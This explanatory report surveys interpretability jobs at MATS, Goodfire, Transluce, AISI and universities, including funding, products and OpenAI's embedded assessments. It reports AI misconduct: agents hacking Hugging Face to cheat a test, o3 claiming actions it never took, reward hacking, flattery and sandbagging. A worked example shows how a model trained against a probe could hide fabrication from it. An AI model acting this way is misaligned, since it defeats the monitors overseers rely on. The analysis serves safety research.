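MATS reports that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have helped found an organisation or start-up in the field. In its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS counted more than 200 people at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and the UK's AI Security Institute. MATS says its alumni founded Timaeus and Simplex, which both work on interpretability. Alumni also founded Apollo, which no longer works on interpretability.

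The 80 per cent figure probably makes the programme look somewhat more successful than it is. MATS warns in its selection analysis that its alumni survey is voluntary and attracts more successful alumni, and the 80 per cent may rest partly on the same kind of voluntary reporting. The figure also covers people who finished before applications doubled and before the number of fellows elsewhere reached the thousands. "Working in AI safety" can include a temporary grant or another fellowship. MATS also selects strong candidates, some of whom would have found jobs without it.

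MATS does not appear to have published how many alumni hold interpretability jobs. Nanda's record as a mentor is the best substitute. By August 2025 he had mentored about 50 junior researchers, most or all of them through MATS, and seven were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. Two more led research teams at the AI Security Institute. Most of the rest are unaccounted for, and some must still have been students or working on interpretability at universities and smaller organisations. Even so, a place in Nanda's stream, probably the best known in interpretability, did not usually lead to an interpretability job at a leading company.

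Mentors were more hopeful about the winter 2023-24 cohort, in which interpretability was dominant. They thought 77 per cent of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41 per cent could get an offer from an AI company's safety team. They were judging ability, and there may not have been enough openings for all 41 per cent.

An employer's own fellowship may be a more direct route to a job. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's first fellows later joined the company full-time. Its own staff had supervised them, so it did not have to rely on outside recommendations. The cohort worked on several kinds of safety research, however, and Anthropic does not seem to have said how many of those it hired went into interpretability.

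## Goodfire: interpretability jobs paid for by venture capital

Few employers have created interpretability jobs as quickly as Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that had about 29 people in September 2025, little more than a year after it opened. Investors probably pay for most of these jobs, since they have put in more than $200 million and Goodfire does not appear to have published any revenue figures. The jobs therefore depend on a bet that interpretability will become a big business.

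### Three funding rounds

Eric Ho and Dan Balsam worked together at RippleMatch, a recruiting start-up, and left in 2023 because they wanted to reduce the risks of AI. That December, Ho argued on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that for-profit companies could grow much faster than non-profits and would bring new money into safety work. Tom McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, had similar ideas, and the three started Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. Ho was right about the money in Goodfire's case. The company had already raised its first $7 million by December 2024, when Apollo's leaders were still looking for a large donor to support their interpretability work.

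Lightspeed Venture Partners led that first round in August 2024. Deng said in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (2024) that the company would use the money to expand its engineering and research team and improve its technology. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit but doesn't oblige investors to keep funding research.

Goodfire raised a further $50 million in April 2025, in a round led by Menlo Ventures that valued the company at $200 million. Anthropic also took part, in what Contrary Research describes as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* says Goodfire planned to spend the money on research and on Ember, its first product.

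In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, more than six times its valuation ten months earlier. B Capital led the round. It had already invested in 2025, so the new valuation partly reflected the view of an existing shareholder. New investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive (Chowdhry, 2026, *Goodfire*). Goodfire does not appear to have raised more money since.

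| Round | Amount | Valuation | Nearest staff count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | unknown | at least 7 by December 2024 |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | $200 million | about 29 in September 2025 |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | more than 40 when it was announced |

The first count is the number of people who had signed posts on Goodfire's blog by the end of 2024, so it may leave some out. The last comes from a Latent Space podcast interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, with Mark Bissell, an engineer who was one of roughly the first ten employees. All three counts include people who build products or run the business, so they overstate the number of researchers.

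Most of the growth in the table happened before the Series B, the largest round. Goodfire used the earlier $57 million to grow from a handful of people to more than 40, about as many as Anthropic's whole interpretability team had in 2025. There is no good count from after February 2026, so it is hard to say how many jobs the Series B has created.

### How long $150 million might last

To estimate roughly how many jobs the Series B could support, suppose each employee costs $600,000 a year, made up of $350,000 in pay, $50,000 in benefits and office costs, and $200,000 in computing power. These are assumptions, not Goodfire's figures, though the pay is slightly above the minimum Anthropic advertises for a research engineer.

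$150,000,000 ÷ $600,000 = 250 staff-years

If half the staff are researchers, the funding would pay for 125 researcher-years. A company that stayed at 40 people could operate on it for more than six years.

But investors who value a company of 40 people at $1.25 billion expect it to grow. With 40 people in the first year, 80 in the second and 160 in the third, the money would run out after about two years and ten months, near the end of 2028. If each person cost $1 million a year, which is possible for a company that trains and runs very large models, it would run out in the spring of 2028. This illustration leaves out revenue and any money left from earlier rounds, both of which would make the funding last longer.

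### Generalists, academics and fellows

Goodfire hires a wider mix of people than a typical research group. Before joining, Bissell spent about three years at Palantir, a data company, as an engineer working directly with health-care clients. At Goodfire he has built a research demonstration with image models, worked with partners in the life sciences and developed the company's platform. Myra Deng, who wrote the 2024 funding announcement, came from the investment firm Two Sigma. She started as a member of technical staff, helped find an office, and is now head of product. Bissell said most of his colleagues move between roles similarly.

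Some of Goodfire's researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some gave up academic careers, and Lee Sharkey brought his work on parameter decomposition from Apollo. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, praised the team in Goodfire's 2024 announcement and later joined the company.

Goodfire announced a fellowship in October 2025, about six months after the Series A. The number of places is unclear. Two of the fellows worked with Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a Goodfire researcher, on a paper that compares steering with giving a model examples in its prompt. If a prompt contains enough examples of bad behaviour, a model may start to copy them. The paper treats both methods as ways of shifting the model's beliefs, in the sense used in Bayesian statistics, and uses steering experiments to predict how many examples will be enough. Bissell said you could almost write a formula for converting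 one method into the other. A mathematician might enjoy this kind of work, but it involves running experiments as well as deriving formulas.

Goodfire also needs engineers who can make research methods work on very large models. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company's engineers copied out activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, by making small changes to the software that runs it. They collected three billion activations overnight. Anthropic has recently advertised jobs that call for similar skills.

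In both its first and latest funding announcements, Goodfire invites "agentic, mission-driven" people to apply ("agentic" here means quick to take the initiative), but it doesn't give the number of openings in either.

### From an online tool to custom work

In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, which let customers change the behaviour of an open model by turning its internal features up or down. Goodfire ran the model on its own servers and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the features. A customer who wanted shorter answers could search for a feature related to conciseness and strengthen it. Goodfire said at launch that its early partners included Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer; Haize Labs, which tests AI systems for weaknesses; and Apollo.

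In August 2025 Goodfire charged $1.90 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer processed with the larger of two models, and $0.35 with the smaller, according to Contrary Research. It also limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used the larger model at this limit, day and night for a year, would have paid

50,000 × 525,600 minutes × $1.90 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $50,000

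At the assumed cost of $600,000 per employee, Goodfire would have needed 12 such customers to pay for each one. Usage was nearly tripling every month, but the starting level is unknown and many of the users were researchers. Standard Ember subscriptions could hardly have supported a company of 29 people. Larger customers may have negotiated higher limits and paid far more.

Ember also had a more basic weakness. Deng said that steering through the first version did not work as well as prompting or fine-tuning, which developers could already do without Goodfire. The company went back to research on steering. In early 2026 Bissell made Kimi K2 talk in Gen Z slang by strengthening one feature while the model was looking for a bug in some code, and the model went on using its tools. The engineering was impressive, but one of the interviewers wondered what a business would do with it. Deng thought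 that adapting models this quickly would clearly be valuable, but admitted "it's not clear what the product is at the end of the day".

Goodfire helped Rakuten detect personal information in customers' messages so that Rakuten could remove it before passing the text to other companies' systems. The work was harder than a typical research problem because Goodfire could not train its detectors on real customers' private data. It trained them on invented examples and hoped they would work on the real messages. The detectors also had to handle both English and Japanese, and to mark the exact words to remove instead of flagging a whole sentence.

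An SAE-based detector generalised best in this case, which Deng attributed to noisy training data. She said that with cleaner data, probes trained directly on activations were often better at detecting things like harmful intent. Google DeepMind had found much the same. Either kind of detector is much cheaper than the usual alternative of having a second language model check every message.

Goodfire's other main market is science. Researchers in biology and medicine increasingly train models on data that people find hard to read, such as DNA sequences, and would like to know what the models have learned. Goodfire has worked with the Mayo Clinic and with the Arc Institute, a non-profit that built the DNA model Evo 2. It also works with Prima Mente, a health-care start-up that uses a model to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA. Goodfire's researchers found that the model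 relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which the scientific literature had not covered as a sign of the disease, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many uses). That may be a slight overstatement. A model can rely on a pattern that comes from how a laboratory collected its samples rather than from the disease. Doctors would need to see the pattern hold in new groups of patients before they could use it. Still, a drug company might pay well for leads even if only a few turned out to be right.

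It is unclear how many of these partners pay Goodfire. SiliconANGLE calls Prima Mente a customer, but a non-profit like the Arc Institute may contribute data and expertise instead of money. By September 2026 Goodfire was selling a platform called Silico, with versions for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision. In May it had announced a security certification that large businesses often require of their suppliers. It is evidently trying to win bigger contracts, and it also assesses models for OpenAI. None of this shows how much customers contribute to its payroll.

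### Intentional design

In 2024 Goodfire mainly offered tools to inspect and edit models that somebody else had trained. By 2026 it also wanted to change how developers train them, which it calls "intentional design". In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company complains that developers feed a model a lot of data and watch its scores, mostly without knowing what it is learning or why. Goodfire wants to give the model more precise feedback about which parts of an answer were right and what to learn from them.

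Using a colleague's comparison, Bissell likened the problem to raising children with only cookies and slaps on the wrist, never telling them what they did wrong. A model rewarded for answers that users like may learn to be helpful, but also to flatter them.

Goodfire's main example concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Models often have some internal sign that they are unsure, and a probe can look for it. The company used interpretability in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs more than others, and says it cut hallucinations by half. A simple reward of this kind, though not necessarily the one Goodfire used, would be

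reward = quality of the answer − β · p

where p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the model is making something up, and β sets the size of the penalty. An ordinary reward needs a person or another model to check each claim, which is slow and expensive for long answers. A probe gives its verdict almost immediately.

Deng said in February 2026 that Goodfire was concentrating on post-training, when developers adjust a model that has already learned from a large body of text, but she saw no reason why the methods could not work earlier too. Goodfire has an obvious commercial motive, since many companies want to customise open models and Deng said this was still very difficult for anyone who was not an expert in training. More of these companies would probably pay for a better model than for an explanation of their current one.

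### The objection to training with probes

With intentional design, a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it, a problem that a commenter on Gao's essay raised. For example, suppose that the probe from the bank-password example, with weights (1.5, −1, 0) and an offset of −2, now detects made-up facts. Suppose also that inventing a fact produces the same activations as the fraud request, (2, −1, 0.5), so the probe gives the same probability of 0.88.

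Training then penalises the model for high scores. The model might stop inventing facts, as the developers want, or it might shift its activations to (0.5, 1, 3) and keep inventing them. In the second case, the score falls from 2 to −2.25 and the probability to about 0.10. The information may now be in the third activation, which does not affect the probe's score because its weight there is zero. Training rewards both outcomes equally, and the developers could easily mistake the second for success.

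For hallucinations this would be annoying but probably not disastrous, because people can check facts in other ways. Deception is more serious, because developers may have no other good way to detect it. If training ruins their probes, they may be worse off than if they had never had any.

Goodfire essentially argues that training without these tools is already going badly. Deng pointed to models that flatter users or cheat to get a reward, which developers produced by accident with ordinary methods. Goodfire calls the ordinary approach "ham-fisted" and thinks developers who can see what a model is learning will correct it more precisely and so align it better.

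This is a good argument for looking inside models during training, but it is less convincing as a defence of rewarding a model for a low probe score, because it doesn't show that the probe will still be accurate afterwards. Developers can reduce this risk by having the probe read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's answers. The new model then couldn't evade the probe by changing its own activations, although it might still learn to write answers that fool the copy. Developers could also keep some probes out of training and use them only for testing. Nobody yet knows how well these precautions would work on a much more capable model that was trying to deceive people.

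Some kinds of intentional design carry less risk. If a developer uses interpretability to find misleading examples in the training data and removes them before training, the model gets no direct reward for changing what a probe detects. The objection is strongest when an interpretability tool repeatedly supplies the reward.

Goodfire has a commercial reason to be careful about training models against its probes, because it also develops monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a paper with 18 authors, describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a better score. A customer who trained a model to satisfy those probes could no longer fully trust them as monitors. The company therefore needs people who can build probes and people who can test whether they still work after training. Someone who joins mainly for safety reasons should ask which probes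 the company keeps out of training and who makes that decision.

### What could end these jobs

Goodfire could run out of money before it has enough paying customers. If it grows quickly, it will probably need another funding round by 2028, and investors will want to see revenue or at least a strong reason to expect it. A fall in enthusiasm for AI companies could hurt Goodfire even if its research were going well. Unlike Anthropic, Goodfire has no much larger business that can pay for its interpretability team.

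The best evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that this danger is not immediate. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, spoke to Goodfire several times. One buyer's interest does not guarantee a high price in Goodfire's next funding round, and it took these breaches to raise OpenAI's interest.

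A sale could put some of the jobs at risk. OpenAI would presumably want the people who study language models, but might have little use for those who study DNA or sell software to hospitals. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Contrary Research had warned in 2025 that large technology companies sometimes hire a start-up's best people without buying the company. In that case the researchers they hired would do well, but the rest might be left at a firm that had lost its main attraction for investors. The talks with OpenAI also covered a possible partnership, and no purchase appears to have followed.

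Competition is a slower threat. The leading AI companies can build their own tools, as Anthropic, one of Goodfire's investors, already does. Smaller customers can get a lot from free software, and if a simple probe is enough, a competent engineer may be able to train one without Goodfire. The company is safest doing work that is too specialised for most customers to do themselves and too far from the leading labs' main business to interest them, which may be why it has put so much effort into biology.

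Other interpretability start-ups could not hire many of Goodfire's staff. Contrary Research lists Tilde, which had raised $8 million by August 2025, and Wisent, which had raised at most £500,000. Venture capital has therefore created a sizeable number of interpretability jobs at Goodfire but very few elsewhere. Goodfire's researchers could apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but they would compete with one another if they all had to leave at once.

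Goodfire could also succeed and still need fewer interpretability specialists. Bissell described it as "an AI research company above all else" and interpretability as a set of methods it finds useful. It already offers to build custom models for clients. If customers care mostly about how well those models perform, Goodfire may want more people who are good at training models, whether or not they can explain how those models work internally.

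## Transluce and other independent and public employers

Transluce opened in October 2024, a few months after Goodfire. People often describe both as interpretability start-ups, but Transluce is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, so it has no shareholders to take its profits. Wired called it a "nonprofit interpretability startup", according to MIT News.

Transluce has no investors who need it to become worth billions, and no owners whom an AI company could buy out. But its staff get no shares, and it has to keep fundraising. Its target for a whole year was $11 million, while Goodfire raised $150 million in a single round.

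### Who pays for Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, also runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. Sarah Schwettmann, the chief scientist, came from MIT, where she built systems in which AI agents carry out interpretability experiments. The best count of Transluce's staff is still 15, from the September 2025 list of safety organisations.

Transluce said in a fundraising appeal around the end of 2025 that it would spend 60 per cent of the money on expanding its existing research, including new research engineers, an infrastructure team and ten times as much computing power. Another 15 per cent would pay for evaluating new models and urgent risks, and the rest for governance, new projects and overheads. At the $600,000 per employee assumed for Goodfire, the $11 million target would support about 18 people for a year, leaving room for only a few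 more hires. Transluce does not appear to have published how much it raised.

About a fifth of Transluce's funding was earned revenue, which it hoped to build into a sustainable business. Most of the rest came from donors. In an undated copy of *Our Purpose*, Transluce thanks Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, among others. Eric Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences and has also invested in Goodfire, so his money supports interpretability through both donations and investment.

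Employees of AI companies are also important donors. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as personal gifts with no conditions on their use. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. Anthropic's stock market listing has since made many of its employees much richer, so these gifts could grow, though they could also shrink if the share price falls.

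A group that assesses OpenAI while getting much of its money from a rival's staff has a potential conflict of interest. Transluce promises to disclose such funding alongside its findings. It also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in an AI developer from evaluating that developer's systems, which could rule out a former OpenAI engineer who still holds a lot of OpenAI stock.

### From neurons to transcripts

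Transluce initially planned to study models' internals and behaviour together. In the launch letter, its founders imagined letting users search for cases where features related to deception were active inside a model but absent from its output. Its early products included automatic descriptions of what individual neurons respond to, and Monitor, a tool for exploring a model's internal workings.

Transluce's best-known later work needs no access to activations. Docent helps people analyse long transcripts of AI agents, and more than 25 organisations had used it by the time of the appeal. Transluce also tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model often claimed to have taken actions it had not.

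Another project looks for behaviour that is too rare for ordinary testing to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who collects 1,000 replies has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Transluce instead calculates a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows the behaviour, and uses it to train AI "investigators" that search for prompts likely to cause it. A standard bound of this kind, which may differ in detail from Transluce's, is

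log E_p[r(y)] ≥ E_q[log r(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the tested model writes reply y, and r(y) is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the reply matches the behaviour. E_p is the average over the tested model's replies. The tester draws replies from a second model, q, which produces the behaviour much more often, and corrects for the difference between the models. In the simplest case, q always writes the same dangerous reply, which scores 1. If the tested model has a 1 in 20,000 chance of writing that reply, its average score is at least 1 in 20,000 by the bound, even if the tester never sees the tested model write it.

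The investigators found open models that sometimes recommended self-harm. *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page run by the popular mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, features this research in its entry for Transluce. That is a sensible way to attract mathematicians, but the research applies probability to a model's outputs, so a candidate who knew only the theory of features would have little use for that theory here.

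Transluce still does interpretability research. It has trained models to explain their own activations in words, as Anthropic later did on a larger scale, and has traced small circuits of neurons. In a comment on the appeal, Nanda encouraged others to donate and praised Transluce for arguing that researchers can find circuits in ordinary neurons without more elaborate tools. But by November 2026, Transluce's website grouped its research under incident investigations, evaluations and training models for oversight.

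Transluce's vacancies have broadened in the same way. Job-board copies, mostly undated, show that it wanted an "AI Behavior Engineer" to work with outside experts on measuring and shaping what models do. It also sought researchers who knew about mental health or child safety and had enough technical skill to improve evaluations, and it advertised a fellowship in governance and policy. A more conventional machine learning post involved designing efficient systems and getting results on its main research projects.

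People who want to study model internals may have a better chance through Transluce's fellowship places. MATS lists interpretability among the interests of Steinhardt, Schwettmann and founding team member Neil Chowdhury, though all three also supervise work on evaluations.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Goodfire recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on a test. In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models.

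| Assessor | Main question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Do models try to undermine their developers' controls, and would anyone notice? | Models saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What is going wrong inside models during training? | Model internals |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests missed? | Models saved during training, transcripts, monitoring records |
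| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | Those tests, transcripts, the models' unedited written reasoning |

Only Goodfire's assignment is mainly about model internals. Apollo and METR may be able to examine activations in the saved models, but the published plans focus on behaviour and written reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does not mention activations, although its staff may use some of their own tools on the models.

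Apollo's six evaluators will stay for only four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks from early December, and the two sides plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI is paying for computing power and equipment, but Transluce is not accepting payment, so its donors are in effect paying for the staff.

OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Both groups can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

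Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. The public may therefore learn least about the newest models, which probably most need outside scrutiny.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

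### Is assessment creating interpretability jobs?

Outside assessment has so far created very few interpretability jobs. Apollo's six people working for four months amount to two person-years, and they are evaluators. If Transluce sent three people for six weeks, that would add about four person-months. Goodfire's researchers are doing interpretability, but they already had jobs, and the number at OpenAI is unknown.

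Anthropic's parallel programme does little to change this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR and named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. None of the three is mainly an interpretability group.

Goodfire also fits least well with the standards that evaluators want. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, as Transluce's *Governance* explains, so it has an interest in rules that suit non-profits. The argument is still a good one, because an assessor that hopes to sell software to a company has a reason to soften its criticism.

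Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an approach from OpenAI to buy it, which suggests it values its independence. But if AI companies adopted the forum's conditions, Goodfire might have to choose between selling to them and assessing them. The remaining assessors would then need their own interpretability staff or have to work without any.

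These groups may well want interpretability staff within a few years. Apollo, for example, is checking a claim that the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine controls would be detectable. If models' written reasoning stops revealing such attempts, Apollo will need the interpretability skills it gave up. For now, someone who can design a fair test and read thousands of transcripts is more useful to most of these groups than someone who can train a sparse autoencoder.

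### Government and university posts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a Model Transparency team. The team advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* with expertise in technical AI safety, with interpretability as one of several acceptable backgrounds. Its recent projects included exercises in which one group tries to discover whether another has trained a model to underperform on purpose.

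According to a job-board copy of the vacancy, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted someone to use probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) to find problems that behavioural tests miss. The job also included comparing how easy it is to monitor the written reasoning of models from different companies. Few other employers could offer this work, because it relies on AISI's access to reasoning from several leading labs. In May 2026, AISI published a post by the team on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

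AISI does not appear to have published the team's size or how long its posts last. British government departments usually get multi-year budgets, which gives some protection against a bad year for donations or technology shares. But the work has to remain useful to officials, and a new government could change the priorities.

David Bau's group at Northeastern University in Boston had 12 people on the September 2025 list. Universities offer beginners longer terms. American doctoral students typically spend five or six years on their degrees, so they usually have more time to develop an unusual idea than a new employee at Google DeepMind would. The grants that help pay for them often run for about three years, so a supervisor may need to win a second grant before a student finishes. Postdoctoral posts are much shorter than doctorates, often two or three years.

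Small grant-funded groups can change quickly. Timaeus, which had eight people in the same list, joined researchers from AISI's alignment team in 2026 to form Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Sequent is a non-profit, like Transluce, although Clark calls it a start-up in the headline. Timaeus's staff and research aims may continue at Sequent, so a group's disappearance from a list of employers does not always mean that its jobs have gone.

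### How long each kind of money lasts

Large donations can support a nonprofit for several years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is open about its reserves but is not an interpretability group, went six years without a fundraiser because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026. At that rate, its reserves would last 15 months without new gifts, short of its goal of at least two years.

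| Source of money | Example | Likely term |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's own budget | Anthropic | No fixed end, but managers can change priorities at any time |
| Venture capital | Goodfire | Until about 2028 if it grows quickly |
| Donations | Transluce, MIRI | One or two years at a time, occasionally much longer |
| Embedded assessment | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks to four months |
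| Government budget | AISI | Usually several years |
| University place | David Bau's group | Five or six years for a doctorate, two or three for a postdoc |

Job security depends on the conditions attached to an employer's funding as well as how long the funding lasts. Unrestricted donations make it easier for an organisation to survive, because it can move staff to whatever work seems most important, but that work may not be interpretability. A grant for a particular interpretability project keeps the work on that subject for a few years and then ends. Before accepting a job at a small non-profit, a candidate should ask how many months of spending it has in the bank and whether any of that money must be spent on interpretability.

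## Theorists and mathematicians: what employers want from them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not advertised any interpretability job that consists mainly of writing proofs. Yet the mentors who choose interpretability fellows at MATS seem to value mathematics above every other skill on an application. They may want mathematicians to work on their experiments. A few employers pay people to develop theories of what happens inside neural networks, but all of these employers were tiny until 2026.

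### What MATS mentors looked for in summer 2026

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS had a language model grade applicants before they could apply to particular streams. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares those grades with the mentors' choices. Eight streams in empirical interpretability put 41 of their 604 applicants (6.8 per cent) on ranked lists, while streams in AI control and oversight ranked 9.4 per cent of theirs. The eight exclude Neel Nanda's stream because he runs his own selection.

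The analysis uses logistic regression, the same kind of formula that turns a linear probe's score into a probability. Here the formula adds up weighted grades instead of weighted activations:

log-odds = c + 1.16·(mathematics) + 0.81·(research skills) + 0.23·(machine learning engineering) + 0.21·(soft skills) + 0.09·(software engineering)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that at least one of the eight streams ranks the applicant, and c is a constant. Each grade is measured in standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance from the average) above or below the average applicant's. MATS also marked down research experience that was far from a stream's subject.

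Adding 1.16 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^1.16, or about 3.2. If an applicant with a 7 per cent chance of making a ranked list had a mathematics grade one standard deviation higher, and nothing else changed, her chance would be about 19 per cent. The same improvement in research skills alone would raise her chance from 7 to about 14 per cent, and in software engineering alone to less than 8 per cent.

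| | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Ranked applicants | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| Weight on mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Weight on research skills | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Weight on machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Weight on software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
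| Weight on soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

MATS's central score gave mathematics much less weight. Technical skills made up 35 per cent of that score, and mathematics made up 20 per cent of technical skills, so it counted for 7 per cent of the total. Machine learning engineering counted for 17.5 per cent. If one applicant had 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 4 for machine learning engineering, and another had the reverse, with the same scores otherwise, the engineer would finish 0.63 points ahead. The interpretability mentors would probably have preferred the mathematician, but MATS used the central score to decide who could apply to them, so she might not have been able to.

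A low weight for mathematics looks reasonable for the empirical track as a whole. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that mathematics predicted mentors' choices across the track less well than its share of the technical score would suggest, and machine learning engineering did worse still. The analysis recommends trying a separate score for each family of streams, which would help mathematicians who want to do interpretability. MATS does not appear to have said whether it did this for the autumn.

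### How far to trust the result

Only 325 of the 604 applicants had complete grades. MATS does not report how many of them were ranked, but it would be about 22 if the gaps were random and cannot be more than 41. A common rule of thumb is that a regression needs at least ten successes per factor, which means 50 here. MATS gives no margin of error, but a rough calculation suggests that the true multiplier could be between about 1.8 and nearly 6. Even 1.8 would make mathematics important, though perhaps no more so than research skills.

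One or two unusual mentors could also have produced much of the effect. The eight streams ranked about five people each on average, so a single stream that ranked ten mathematicians would account for a quarter of the total. MATS counted any interpretability stream open to empirical applicants, and some of these may have been open to theorists too.

The analysis is unsigned, and its text contradicts its table. The text describes the control streams' weight on mathematics as "strongly negative", but the table gives +0.15. The text also gives 593 applicants to interpretability streams where the table has 604, so it may describe an earlier run. The table is probably more accurate, but the exact size of the coefficient is unreliable.

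### The theory track

Applicants could choose one or more of five tracks, including one for theory. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results by track, with percentages of the original applicants added here:

| Stage | Theory | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Could apply to particular streams | 229 (33%) | 638 (38%) |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 (11%) | 147 (9%) |
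| Received an offer | 36 (5%) | 107 (6%) |

Mentors ranked a larger share of the theory applicants, but only 48 per cent of those they ranked got an offer, compared with 73 per cent on the empirical track. The rest went on a waiting list of 63 people, 39 of whom had chosen theory. Theory mentors may have had too few places for the people they liked, or may just have written longer lists. MATS does not seem to have published the number of places in theory streams, which would help to show which explanation is right.

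The 36 theory offers cannot be counted as 36 places for theorists, because the tracks overlap a lot. MATS made 126 offers, but the totals for the five tracks add up to 186. Only 19 offers went to people who had not chosen the empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 theory offers went to people who had chosen both. Some of them may have spent the summer running experiments. The figures are an even weaker guide to permanent jobs, since a MATS place lasts about three months.

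### Wanting mathematicians without wanting theory

The mentors in the regression ran streams open to empirical applicants, so most of their fellows probably spent the summer testing hypotheses on models. The large coefficient is therefore evidence that mentors want experimenters who are good at mathematics. Someone who understands linear algebra well will notice sooner that two directions in a model's activations are nearly the same, or that an impressive plot is an artifact of how the data was scaled. The mathematics grade may also partly measure how quickly a person learns, in which case mentors would value it even for projects that need very little mathematics.

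Job postings at the labs fit this reading. Anthropic accepts scientists from any field but expects them to run experiments, and OpenAI asks for quantitative reasoning and research engineering. FAR.AI, the non-profit where Stefan Heimersheim worked after Apollo, is open to unusual backgrounds, but its *Research Scientist* posting suggests a doctorate or several years of research in computer science, AI, machine learning or statistics, a list that does not include pure mathematics.

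Google DeepMind's safety team does produce theory, but Shah and Farquhar describe it under headings other than Language Model Interpretability. The Causal Alignment group proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that an observer can identify the agent's implicit beliefs from its behaviour. The group hopes to build a theory of "behavioural interpretability", but this would mean inferring an agent's beliefs from its actions, without looking at activations.

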